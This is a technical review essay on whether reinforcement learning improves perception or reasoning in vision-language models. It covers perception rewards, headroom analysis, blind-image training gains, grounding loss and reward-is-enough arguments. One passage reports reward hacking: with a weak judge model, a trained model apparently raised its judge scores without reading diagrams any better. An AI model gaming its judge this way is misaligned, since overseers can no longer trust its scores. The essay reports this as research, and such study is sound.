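Under the outcome reward, three correct readings score zero, and GRPO penalizes them exactly as much as the misreadings. It still favors correct reading overall, because the one fully correct answer has a large positive advantage, but the signal is weak. In this example, the reward correlates at 0.38 with correct reading and 0.65 with correct reasoning, close to the values Wu and colleagues measured.

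The example may also explain why extra weight on the transcription backfires in RL. In SFT, every transcription is correct, so more weight strengthens the training toward correct reading. In RL, more weight also strengthens the penalties on the three correct readings.

The outcome reward does not favour reasoning in every task, though. Suppose an answer succeeds only if both parts are right, a fraction $a$ of answers succeed, and a fraction $s$ get one particular part right. The correlation between the reward and that part is then

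$$r = \sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-a)}}$$

This falls as $s$ rises, so the reward is a better signal for whichever ability fails more often. When asked what a number plate says, a model that reads it correctly will nearly always answer correctly, so the outcome reward is almost a reward for reading. That fits the earlier *DeepEyes* results, where RL helped most with finding small details in large photographs.

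The way Wu and colleagues measured reasoning may also explain part of the gap between the correlations. For this test they checked each solution against the model's own transcription. A misread Sudoku digit often leaves a grid with no valid solution, so the answer also counts as a reasoning failure. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence than the experiments in which the researchers changed the reward.

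### Rewarding the reading itself

In those experiments, Wu and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with $\alpha\,a_p + (1-\alpha)\,a$, where $a_p$ is 1 for an exact transcription, $a$ is 1 for a correct final answer, and $\alpha$ is the weight on transcription. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, using the best non-zero $\alpha$ for each setting.

| Training (% solved) | Qwen, graphs | InternVL, graphs | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
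|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| RL, outcome reward only | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| RL, with perception reward | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |

The perception reward helped in three settings and hurt in one, InternVL on Sudoku, where the score fell by 1.6 points. Most of these differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers ran most settings once, but they ran one Sudoku setting with $\alpha = 0.8$ five times and got a mean of 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Neither the 1.6-point loss nor the 2.0-point gain on graph colouring is larger than that standard deviation. The 6-point gain for Qwen on Sudoku is more convincing, though the repeated runs suggest it is closer to 4.

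Under the mixed reward, the three answers in the invented example that read the grid correctly but failed to solve it have a positive advantage, so GRPO reinforces their faulty reasoning along with their reading. In the experiments, a larger $\alpha$ likewise tended to improve reading and weaken reasoning.

Most real images have no exact transcription to check against, so Wu and colleagues looked for substitutes. They measured how closely each one agreed with true reading accuracy:

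- CLIP's score for how well the transcription matches the image was nearly useless, with a correlation between 0.00 and 0.08.
- A self-reward has the model solve the puzzle again from its own transcription, without the image. One attempt gave a correlation of 0.32 to 0.47, and the average of four attempts gave 0.66 to 0.71.
- A comparison with a transcription by Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.96 on graphs and 0.72 to 0.75 on Sudoku.

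On graph colouring, the Gemini-based reward raised Qwen's reading accuracy from 22.6% to 25.0%, nearly as much as the perfect reward, which raised it to 25.4%. Even with the perfect reward, Qwen still misread about three quarters of the graphs. Reward coupling is a problem, but fixing it did not make Qwen read the graphs well in 100 steps of training. SFT with NGDiff also solved more of these graphs than RL with the perfect perception reward (25.0% against 22.4%).

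A perception reward produced only small gains on ordinary benchmarks. With a larger Qwen model as judge, the score rose by 1.3 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro, and did not change on HallusionBench.

### How many errors better vision would fix

Puzzles with exact transcriptions are rare, so *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PARA for ordinary benchmarks. It counts how many of a model's errors could be fixed by better vision or better reasoning.

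To measure perceptual headroom, a stronger model describes the image in detail without seeing the question. The weaker model then answers the question twice, once from the description alone and once from the image and description together. An error counts as recovered if either answer is correct.

The test for reasoning headroom swaps the two models' roles. The weaker model describes the image, and the stronger one answers from that description. An error counts as recovered only if the stronger model can also answer the question from the image itself.

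Yang and colleagues used two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and counted an error as recovered if either one led to a correct answer. Headroom is the share of all errors that were recovered. They applied the method to four VLMs and 17 benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. The table lists perceptual headroom first, then reasoning headroom.

| Benchmark (% of errors) | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B |
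|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 43 / 20 | 42 / 13 | 38 / 19 | 35 / 16 |
| MathVista | 24 / 9 | 15 / 6 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 9 |
| MMMU | 41 / 64 | 46 / 57 | 51 / 52 | 47 / 54 |
| MME | 55 / 70 | 38 / 47 | 55 / 53 | 79 / 51 |
| Mean of 17 benchmarks | 46 / 43 | 43 / 36 | 45 / 33 | 48 / 36 |

The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because either improvement would fix some of the same errors. On MMMU, better vision would fix 41% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors and better reasoning 64%, but together they would fix only about 73%. The bottleneck depends on the model as well as the benchmark. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, both Qwen models would benefit more from better reasoning, while Gemma would benefit far more from better vision. Even on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, better vision would fix more errors than better reasoning in all four models.

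However, the method favours perception. Each error gets four chances of recovery through vision (two descriptions, each with and without the image) but only two through reasoning, with an extra condition. A model that guessed at random among four options on each try would recover 68% of its errors in four tries and 44% in two. The real models don't guess at random, but nine of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some recoveries must be luck. The extra chances may explain part of the average lead of perceptual headroom over reasoning headroom.

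The sample also contains few errors on benchmarks where models do well. Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 92% on ScienceQA, so it makes roughly 17 errors on 200 questions, and each recovered error accounts for about 6% of its headroom.

### Text as a stand-in for vision

PARA relies on a written description to represent what a model has seen. Yang and colleagues checked this by having each VLM answer questions from its own description and comparing its scores with those it got from the image. The two scores were closely correlated across models and benchmarks ($R^2 = 0.97$), and each model's average loss from using the description was between 0.1 and 3.4 points.

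That agreement is less reassuring than it looks because it concerns average scores over whole benchmarks, while PARA uses only the questions a model gets wrong, which are more likely to depend on something hard to describe. A close match could also mean that the model turns the image into something like words anyway, as Chen and colleagues suspected in their BabyVision study, or that most of the questions can be answered from a description alone.

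A description written without knowledge of the question may also leave out the detail the question is about. If the weaker model saw a small crack in a pipe but didn't mention it, the stronger model will fail, and PARA will underestimate the headroom for reasoning. Other visual information is hard to put into words, such as the exact course of a rope through a tangle. A stronger model's description can't supply that either, so PARA underestimates perceptual headroom on the tasks where VLMs see worst. On PerceptionBench, about half of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors persisted whichever kind of help it received.

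A description can also include some of the reasoning. In one example from the paper, the task is to find real GDP at the point where two lines on an economics chart cross. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 500. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had not seen the question, wrote that both lines pass through a point at 400, and with that description Qwen answered correctly. Yang and colleagues count this as a recovered perception error, but the description also singled out the point needed to answer the question, which is part of the reasoning.

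### Whether RL gains shrink as perceptual headroom grows

Yang and colleagues trained the two Qwen models with RL and compared each model's relative gain on a benchmark with its headroom on that benchmark before training. They report that gains were smaller where perceptual headroom was larger, and larger where better reasoning would fix a larger share of the recoverable errors. They interpret this as evidence that current RL uses reasoning headroom better than perceptual headroom.

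The paper gives GRPO scores for seven benchmarks, from which I calculated the relative gains in this table.

| Benchmark | Headroom, 2B (%) | GRPO gain, 2B (%) | Headroom, 4B (%) | GRPO gain, 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 22 | +34 | 32 | +22 |
| MMMU | 41 | +5 | 46 | +3 |
| PerceptionBench | 43 | −6 | 42 | +4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 46 | +11 | 43 | +6 |
| VisNumBench | 54 | +1 | 54 | +5 |
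| MME | 55 | +8 | 38 | 0 |
| ScienceQA | 73 | +2 | 70 | +2 |

The correlation between headroom and gain is −0.65 for the smaller model and −0.48 for the larger one, but it is close to zero for both without MATH-Vision, a set of competition mathematics problems. Measuring relative gain also favours this pattern. MATH-Vision started at 13.5% for the smaller model, so a few points make a large relative gain, while ScienceQA started at 86.1% and had little room to improve. The researchers' plots may include more results, but these scores provide little support for a general law.

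These scores give no firmer support to the claim about reasoning. Yang and colleagues take the errors that either kind of help would fix and calculate the share that better reasoning would fix. For GRPO, this share has a correlation of 0.42 with the smaller model's gains and 0.01 with the larger model's.

### Training the model's attention

The researchers think ordinary RL improves perception poorly because its reward affects visual attention only indirectly. The reward changes the probabilities of the output words, and attention changes only as far as that helps produce those words. The effect is indirect, but that does not show that the signal is weak, since nearly all training of a network's inner layers is indirect in the same way.

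Their remedy, GRAD (Group-Relative Attention Distillation), adds a loss on the attention itself. For each question:

1. The model writes eight answers, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. The program picks the answer with the highest reward, or the shortest one if several tie.
3. It records how much attention that answer paid to each part of the image, averaged over all its words.
4. Training pulls the attention of the below-average answers toward that pattern, and pulls harder the worse the answer was.

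The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRAD}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}} \max(-\hat{A}_i, 0)\; D_{\text{JS}}\!\left(\bar p_i \,\Vert\, \hat p\right)$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of below-average answers, $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $\bar p_i$ is its attention pattern, $\hat p$ is that of the best answer in its group, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. No teacher model or human label is needed.

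Across the seven benchmarks, the smaller Qwen model averaged 44.0 before training, 46.5 after GRPO and 49.4 after GRPO with GRAD. The larger model averaged 54.6, 57.0 and 59.5. GRAD also lowered perceptual headroom on five benchmarks, compared with two for GRPO alone. Using the attention of a random answer from the group as the target, instead of the best answer's, reduced the smaller model's average to 45.5, so the choice of target matters.

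GRAD only partly solves the problem it was designed for, because it chooses its target by outcome reward. If the best answer was a lucky guess, GRAD trains the model to look where it looked when it guessed. The model can also look in the right place and misread what is there. On PerceptionBench, the larger model scored 25.7% with GRPO alone, 27.9% with GRAD, and 29.1% with Vision-SR1, which adds a reward for perception. The researchers used a single random seed, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

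### Two studies that disagree

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on geometry problems with GRPO and a reward based on the final answer. Human annotators read solutions the models wrote before and after training to 50 geometry problems from MathVista, and counted a perception error if a solution contained a wrong statement about the image that mattered for the answer.

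After RL, Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but its solutions with correct perception rose only from 22 to 24. Xiao and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which counts only the problems that one version read better than the other. The trained model read four of these six problems better and two worse. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen 69% of the time. For the older Qwen2-VL, the split was five to one, and one at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. They concluded that ordinary RL does not significantly improve perception.

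The test had little chance of detecting an improvement, because with only six differing problems, the result would have been significant only if all six had gone the same way. Both models scored slightly higher after training, and in the combined results nine of the 12 differing problems favour the trained models ($p \approx 0.15$). This is consistent with no improvement, but also with a moderate one.

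Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*. Their benchmark, MathLens, has 926 geometry problems, each generated from a formal list of facts. From each list the researchers made diagrams, a complete text description, and about seven perception questions, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees. Errors on the text description count as reasoning failures, and errors on the perception questions as perception failures.

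The researchers tested released models before and after their developers had trained them with RL. In every family, the RL-trained model answered the perception questions better than the original, and the researchers concluded that RL primarily improves perception. Their results on the full problems were more mixed. The table gives the change in accuracy during the RL stage, calculated from their scores on those problems.

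| Model family | Training before RL | Change with text description | Change with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker-7B | None | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| ShareVL-R1-7B | None | +3.2 | +2.2 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT with images | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Vision-R1-7B | SFT with images | +13.4 | +9.2 |
| Revisual-R1-7B | SFT on text only | +1.5 | +6.6 |
| OVR-7B | SFT on text only | +4.2 | +5.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | Not disclosed | +29.2 | +15.2 |

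Three of the seven model families gained more from RL when they had a text description, which they could read without vision. The claim that RL mainly improves perception fits Revisual-R1 best. As Chung and colleagues acknowledge, these models also differ in training data and settings, so the table cannot isolate the effect of RL.

The studies measured different things and called them all perception. Wu and colleagues required an exact copy of the whole image, and Xiao and colleagues required a written solution with no important misreading. Chung and colleagues asked about one fact at a time and offered two options, so a model could get half the questions right by guessing. It could also reason its way to an answer. Training on text alone raised Revisual-R1's accuracy on questions about angle size from 68.1% to 82.3%. Chung and colleagues attribute part of such gains to models reconsidering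 their first impression, and found more uses of "wait" in answers that training had corrected. Some of the perception score therefore measures reasoning.

The models had also reached different stages of training. Text-only SFT had already made Revisual-R1 and OVR much better at geometry, so misread diagrams caused a larger share of their remaining errors. An outcome reward is then a better signal for reading diagrams, because it tracks whichever ability fails more often. The models of Xiao and colleagues had no such training. In the graph-colouring test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen still failed more than two thirds of the puzzles after RL, even with a correct transcription. If this explanation is right, both results could hold for their own models, because RL first improves whichever ability is weaker.

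Xiao and colleagues also tried a perception reward. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 1,442 geometry problems and another model extract the facts it had read from each diagram, such as the length of a line. They then rewarded the VLM for each of these facts that a judging model found in its solution. On the 50 problems, the trained model read ten better than the original and two worse ($p = 0.04$). It averaged 53.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.6 for ordinary GRPO. About 1.0 of those 2.4 points came from a separate penalty for repetitive text, which they added because the perception reward made its answers more repetitive.

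The reward works only if the judge is good. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly, but the model ended up doing worse on two mathematics benchmarks than it had before training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to get higher scores from the judge without reading the diagrams any better.

### Training perception before reasoning

If one reward can't teach both abilities equally well, developers could train them one at a time. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) introduces PeBR-R1, a model trained with RL first on perception and then on reasoning. Its perception reward includes a CLIP score for how well the model's description matches the image. Wu and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on their puzzles and found it almost unrelated to whether the model had read the puzzle correctly. CLIP may do better on ordinary photographs, where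 a description can be roughly right, than on a list of graph edges, where one missing edge makes the description wrong.

*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) also separates seeing from reasoning and argues that doing so improves post-training. Yang and colleagues group it with methods that train perception first.

Wu and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea with SFT, training their models on transcription alone and then on whole answers. The models began the main training with better reading, but putting more weight on transcription still improved reading at the expense of reasoning. A moderate weight still gave the best results, so the models needed further perception training despite their early gains.

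The MathLens results suggest training reasoning before perception. Revisual-R1 and OVR first learned to reason from text, and RL with an outcome reward then raised their accuracy on diagrams by 5.0 to 6.6 points. If an outcome reward mainly improves a model's weaker ability, it would mostly improve reasoning in a model trained on perception first. The same reward would improve perception more in a model trained on reasoning first, without anyone having to check its transcriptions. Text for training reasoning is also far more plentiful than images with verified descriptions.

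## Whether models learn from the images they are rewarded on

In the MathLens experiments, training on text alone made a model better at answering questions about geometry diagrams, so a gain on an image benchmark need not come from images. To measure how much of RL's gain does come from images, researchers blank out the training images, run the same RL, and test the model with the images restored. The improvement that remains is called a blind gain.

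### Training on grey canvases

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They froze the encoder and ran 100 steps under four conditions, in which the model got the real diagram, a caption in its place, no image, or a plain grey canvas. They then tested every version on the same 601 problems with the real diagrams.

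Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the problems. Training with diagrams raised this by 23.8 points, with captions by 17.1, with no image by 13.7 and with grey canvases by 12.5. The gain with grey canvases was 52% as large as the gain with real diagrams. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 78% as large, with gains of 19.3 points with grey canvases and 24.8 with diagrams.

Some of this could come from learning to format answers so the scoring program can read them, which the untrained 3B model failed to do on 104 problems. On the other 497, grey canvases still recovered 51%.

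A common way to check whether a model uses images is to remove them at test time. When Ye and colleagues did this, the gain from RL shrank to 3.6 points for the 3B model trained on diagrams and 3.2 points for the one trained on grey canvases. This check alone would suggest that both models had learned something visual, although the grey-trained model saw no diagrams during RL.

A gain can depend on seeing images at test even if the model did not learn it from images. Suppose a model reads 60% of diagrams correctly and solves 30% of the problems it has read correctly, so it gets 18% right. Training with grey canvases in place of the diagrams improves its algebra, and it now solves 50% of the problems it reads correctly. Its score rises to 30%, but the whole gain disappears if the diagrams are removed at test, because the model has nothing to apply its algebra to.

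### The same result from other groups

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on three datasets with real or blank images and tested them on four visual mathematics benchmarks. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 physics problems, using black images for the blind version. The table compares their results with those from Geometry3K, with gains in percentage points.

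| Training data | Test | Model size | Gain, real images | Gain, blanked images | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | Geometry3K | 3 billion | 23.8 | 12.5 | 52% |
| Geometry3K | Geometry3K | 7 billion | 24.8 | 19.3 | 78% |
| Geometry3K | Four mathematics benchmarks | 3 billion | 5.0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Geometry3K | Four mathematics benchmarks | 7 billion | 2.6 | 2.3 | 86% |
| MMR1-V0 (mixed visual mathematics) | Four mathematics benchmarks | 3 billion | 8.5 | 7.1 | 83% |
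| MMR1-V0 | Four mathematics benchmarks | 7 billion | 4.4 | 3.9 | 88% |
| CLEVR (questions about simple rendered shapes) | Four mathematics benchmarks | 3 billion | 3.5 | 2.5 | 72% |
| CLEVR | Four mathematics benchmarks | 7 billion | 1.0 | 1.5 | 142% |
| Physics problems | SeePhys Pro, whole problem in the image | 4 billion | 4.4 | 6.6 | 150% |

The shares above 100% come from small gains and probably reflect noise. The 7B model recovered a larger share than the 3B model on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models reach more correct answers without the image, which gives GRPO more to reinforce. With blank images, their 7B model started at 9.7% on Geometry3K and their 3B model at 7.6%.

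A model that cannot see the images can still read the text of the question. When Xiang and colleagues deleted that text as well, the gain on MathVerse was 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and almost nothing with all of it deleted. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the images and removed the text, and the 3B model still made about half of the normal gain. The model seems to need some problem to practise on, but the problem can be incomplete.

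Xiang and colleagues had chosen problems that a language model had classified as unsolvable without their images. Across the set, however, there were still regularities that a model could learn without the images, such as standard formulas, typical answer ranges and multiple-choice options. Filtering out questions answerable from text is therefore not enough to prevent blind gains.

*SeePhys Pro* also tests whether training makes models better at reading images. It has 1,000 physics problems in four versions, which move the information from the text into the image step by step. Before RL, Qwen3-VL-4B solved 9.9% of the text-only versions and 6.4% of the image-only versions. Normal RL raised the scores to 18.3% and 10.8%, and blind RL to 20.9% and 13.0%. Xiang and colleagues stress that the gap widened from 3.5 points to between 7 and 8, but it would also widen if the model got better at physics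 and no better at reading. The ratio of the image-only score to the text-only score is more informative, and it hardly changed, from 0.65 before training to 0.59 after normal RL and 0.62 after blind RL.

Larger models can also improve on visual tasks through RL without images. *Magistral* (2025) reports that text-only RL raised the scores of Mistral's models on the vision version of MMMU-Pro by 12%, to 52.1%. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to sound and video, reporting that text-only training outperformed training on audio-visual data and used less compute.

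### When scores rise and grounding falls

Keeping the images in training does not guarantee that a model learns to use them. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps on Geometry3K with real diagrams, this time letting the encoder change. They also tracked grounding with 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Each pair shares a question asking for the coordinate of a named point, but the plots differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. A model gets credit only for answering both correctly, so one that ignores the image scores zero. The table gives the percentage scores for two runs.

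| Training step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Grounding, run 1 | Grounding, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

The benchmark score more than doubled, but grounding ended four to five points below where it started. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion". The benchmark score also fell after step 200, so part of the late decline may be ordinary overtraining. These runs differed from the 100-step runs in length, data filtering, reward and whether the encoder was trainable, and Ye and colleagues do not claim to know which difference mattered. The loss does not always occur, since 100 steps with real diagrams raised the 7B model's grounding score by 3.5 points.

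Three 3B models trained on grey canvases made surprisingly similar errors. Each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same for all three. They also gave the same wrong answers, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. Models trained on real diagrams made many of these mistakes too, so the training images are unlikely to be the cause.

More limited evidence supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning rewards lowered its perception score by 7%. Most of the publicly released reasoning models in that study also did worse on perception than their starting models, although MiMo-VL-7B-RL stayed close to its SFT version. In *Remember-R1* (2026), GRPO with an accuracy reward raised a 3B model's MathVista score from 51.9 to 60.2, while its score on RealWorldQA, which uses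 everyday photographs, went from 65.2 to 64.8, so reasoning improved while perception stayed about the same.

### Longer reasoning and hallucination

RL often makes answers longer, and long answers may drift from the image. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks, meaning that they made more statements the image did not support. Performance fell less in models trained with RL alone than in those that had SFT first.

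Comparing different models cannot separate the effect of answer length from the effect of training, so Liu and colleagues also varied the length within a model. They computed the average difference between its internal states during long and short answers, then added a multiple of that difference at every layer to make answers longer or shorter. Accuracy rose with length at first and then fell. Mathematics questions benefited from longer reasoning, while accuracy on hallucination tests was highest with short or moderate answers. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered both scores, so some reasoning helps even on perception questions.

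The usual explanation is that attention to the image fades. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to visual tokens peaks within the first few dozen tokens of an answer and then declines steadily, while attention to the model's own text grows. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models attend less to the image than the models they were built from.

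Part of the decline occurs because a model's attention is divided among all the tokens so far and always adds up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over 256 visual tokens and 44 question tokens, the image would get 85% at the start and 32% after 500 more tokens of text. Once a model has written down the lengths of a triangle's sides, it also has less need to attend to the triangle again. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) proposes a different cause, "divergent thinking" in the reasoning.

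Some RL runs increase attention to the image, as Li and colleagues found across diverse training recipes. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report the same in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* for agents trained over many turns in four environments. The agents also got better at answering questions about what they saw. Probes of the language model's layers improved, while probes of the encoder stayed about the same. An agent gets a new image after each action, so its reward may depend more on looking at the image than the reward for a geometry answer does.

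### Scenes that only the image can answer

Ye and colleagues tested this idea directly by building a training set in which the reward depends on looking at the image. One scene is a coordinate plot with eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the altered version paired with it, K8 has moved to (6, −1). K8 is still the lowest point and the question is identical, but the answer is now 6. In other pairs, the change makes a different point the lowest, or alters the picture without affecting the answer.

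The question does not name K8, so the model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate. The researchers call this skill "discovery". They also tested easier versions of the question that name the point or mark it with an arrow, but did not train on them. The training set had 2,880 questions on scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half were discovery questions, and the other half asked only which point satisfied the description.

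Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with ordinary GRPO, with the encoder and projector frozen. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for the required format. On new scenes with 20 points, more than in any training scene, discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Accuracy on the untrained versions also rose, from 62.0% to 95.0% when the question named the point and from 61.0% to 89.0% when an arrow marked it.

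Two control experiments ran for 30 steps with the same questions and reward. In one, grey canvases replaced the images. In the other, the model got both the images and a caption that a larger model had written without access to the question. On the training scenes, the untrained model could answer about half of the discovery questions from the caption alone. The table gives averages over three or four runs.

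| Training, 30 steps | Correct answers by the end of training | Discovery on 20-point scenes, real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 42.5% |
| Grey canvases | 2–5% | 39.3% |
| Images and captions | 97–99% | 54.5% |
| Images only | 97–99% | 74.6% |

The grey-canvas model was almost never right, so training had little correct behaviour to reinforce, which makes its result less surprising. The caption control is stronger evidence. That model had the same images and earned as much reward as the one trained on images alone, but its gain in discovery was about a third as large. Because it could work out the answer from the captions, it learned mostly to use the text.

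### A rule for building training tasks

Ye and colleagues draw a design rule from this, which they call visual resolvability. A correct answer must require the image, and the task must be learnable. To check both, they had the untrained model answer each question 16 times with its image and 16 times without. If $b$ is the share of correct answers with the image and $q$ the share without it, the benefit of the image is

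$$\Delta q = b - q$$

On the constructed questions, $q$ averaged 0.003. For 92.9% of them, the image helped and the model was right on some attempts but not all.

The learnability condition follows from GRPO's subtraction of the group average. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

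A group of five answers, the size used here, has a 94% chance of being mixed (containing both right and wrong answers) when $p$ is 0.5, but only a 1.5% chance when $p$ is 0.003. On Geometry3K, the untrained 3B model gets about 9% of problems right with a grey canvas, so up to 38% of its groups could be mixed. A model that cannot see the images can therefore learn from some groups on Geometry3K but from almost none on the constructed scenes.

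The same reasoning applies to benchmarks, but guessing complicates the measurement. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the untrained 3B model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, so it seems to keep 83% of its accuracy. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse it keeps 85%. Ye and colleagues correct for chance, $c$, with

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images. The corrected figures are 27% for BLINK and 66% for MathVerse, so the two benchmarks are much less alike than they first appear.

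Removing part of an image is a weaker check. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) dropped three quarters of the visual tokens at random, and accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, fell by only about 3%. This does not show that the questions can be answered without the image, because a large object covers many patches and the remaining quarter of them may be enough to reveal it.

Training only on constructed scenes lowered the 7B model's MathVista score from 68.2% to 53.2% after 30 steps. When a third of the training questions were constructed and the rest were ordinary visual questions, the model scored 69.6%, and discovery still improved by 27.5 points, compared with 33.0 for constructed questions alone. Training on ordinary questions alone barely changed discovery. Each mixture had a single run, but these differences are large.

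### Evidence for both sides

Sceptics of RL can point out that half or more of a typical benchmark gain appears without any training images, and that scores can rise while grounding gets worse. The results on constructed scenes are also consistent with the view that pretraining supplies the visual features, since RL left the encoder's parameters unchanged.

Advocates can answer that the language model became much better at using those features, and that the images were responsible. Of the 200 discovery questions on 20-point scenes, 35 involved a point that the untrained model could not identify even when asked only for its label. After 30 training steps, accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 63%, while training on grey canvases left it at 14%. Whether RL created that ability or drew out one already present is a separate dispute. The result also fits the earlier finding that an outcome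 reward tracks whichever ability fails more often, since reading these plots is hard and the reasoning is trivial.

Ye and colleagues trained only two small models from one family, and the scenes are synthetic plots. The new skill carried over to coordinate plots they had built separately, where the share of pairs solved rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but scores on tables and on plots in another style changed by at most 5.3 points. Training on a second constructed set also improved the reading of marked values but not grounding, so building questions around images does not reliably teach a model to find things in them.

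Changing one fact at a time will be harder with photographs. A program can move K8 without moving any other point and compute the new answer exactly. For a street scene, developers would need another way to make such a change, and they would have to measure how much each question depends on its image before training on it.

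## Whether reward can replace pretraining

Every vision-language model described so far had a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model before reinforcement learning began. Some researchers think a system could learn to see from reward alone. Agents that play video games come closest to testing this, because many start from random parameters and learn only from the screen and the score.

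### The claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made the strong version of the claim in *Reward Is Enough*. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises their hypothesis as the idea that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. Perception is one of those abilities. Silver et al. point out that the consequences of failing to recognise a crocodile depend on whether the agent is walking or swimming, a difference that a reward reflects but the label "crocodile" does not.

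The hypothesis concerns what a capable enough learner could eventually do. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience it would need, so evidence that RL learns slowly does not refute the hypothesis. They also leave open how the agent learns internally. An agent might earn more reward by learning to predict what it will see next, and its perception would then come from self-supervision as well as reward.

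*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) denies that reward maximisation explains perception, language or learning. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) more narrowly disputes that treating reward as a single number at each step is the best general approach. Silver and colleagues take this approach, and think a single number can represent weighted combinations of goals and different attitudes to risk. For perception, the practical difficulty is the same as with outcome rewards for VLMs, since one number does not show what went wrong.

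### A version for language models

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that ordinary pretraining on text can do harm. A model can learn to predict the next token from surface patterns, such as which kind of character usually follows a plus sign, without learning to add. They suspect this leaves the model with habits that later RL cannot undo, and they propose training models to reason with RL from the start.

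The precedent for replacing pretraining with reward is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before RL, while its successor AlphaZero started from random parameters, played only against itself and became stronger. The two programs differed in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. The agent trained by reward alone won 100% of games against an agent that had only imitated the top 100 players. It won 66% against an agent that had imitated those players and then trained with RL under a KL penalty, which kept it close to its imitation training, and 92% when that penalty was stricter. The researchers expect that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could become equally good, so the experiment is evidence against the penalty as much as against pretraining.

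They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick out perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%. A copy that had SFT before RL scored 100% on the training questions and 80% on the test. But both copies started from the same pretrained model, so the result is about SFT, not pretraining.

Han and colleagues concede that RL from scratch is infeasible in natural language. A language model chooses each token from about 40,000, so there are about 10²³ possible five-token answers, and a model that writes at random will almost never earn a reward. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that have a small vocabulary and then transferring the learned reasoning to language, though nobody had shown that this works when they wrote.

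None of this tests perception, since a Go program receives the exact position of every stone.

### Learning to see from a game score

Atari games avoid the problem of too many possible answers. An agent chooses among 6 actions in Pong and 18 in Seaquest, and random play occasionally scores a point. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network design on 49 games, starting from random parameters each time. The network received the screen's pixels and learned from changes in the score. Its play across the set was comparable to a professional human tester's, so reward alone can teach a network to pick out balls, paddles and enemies.

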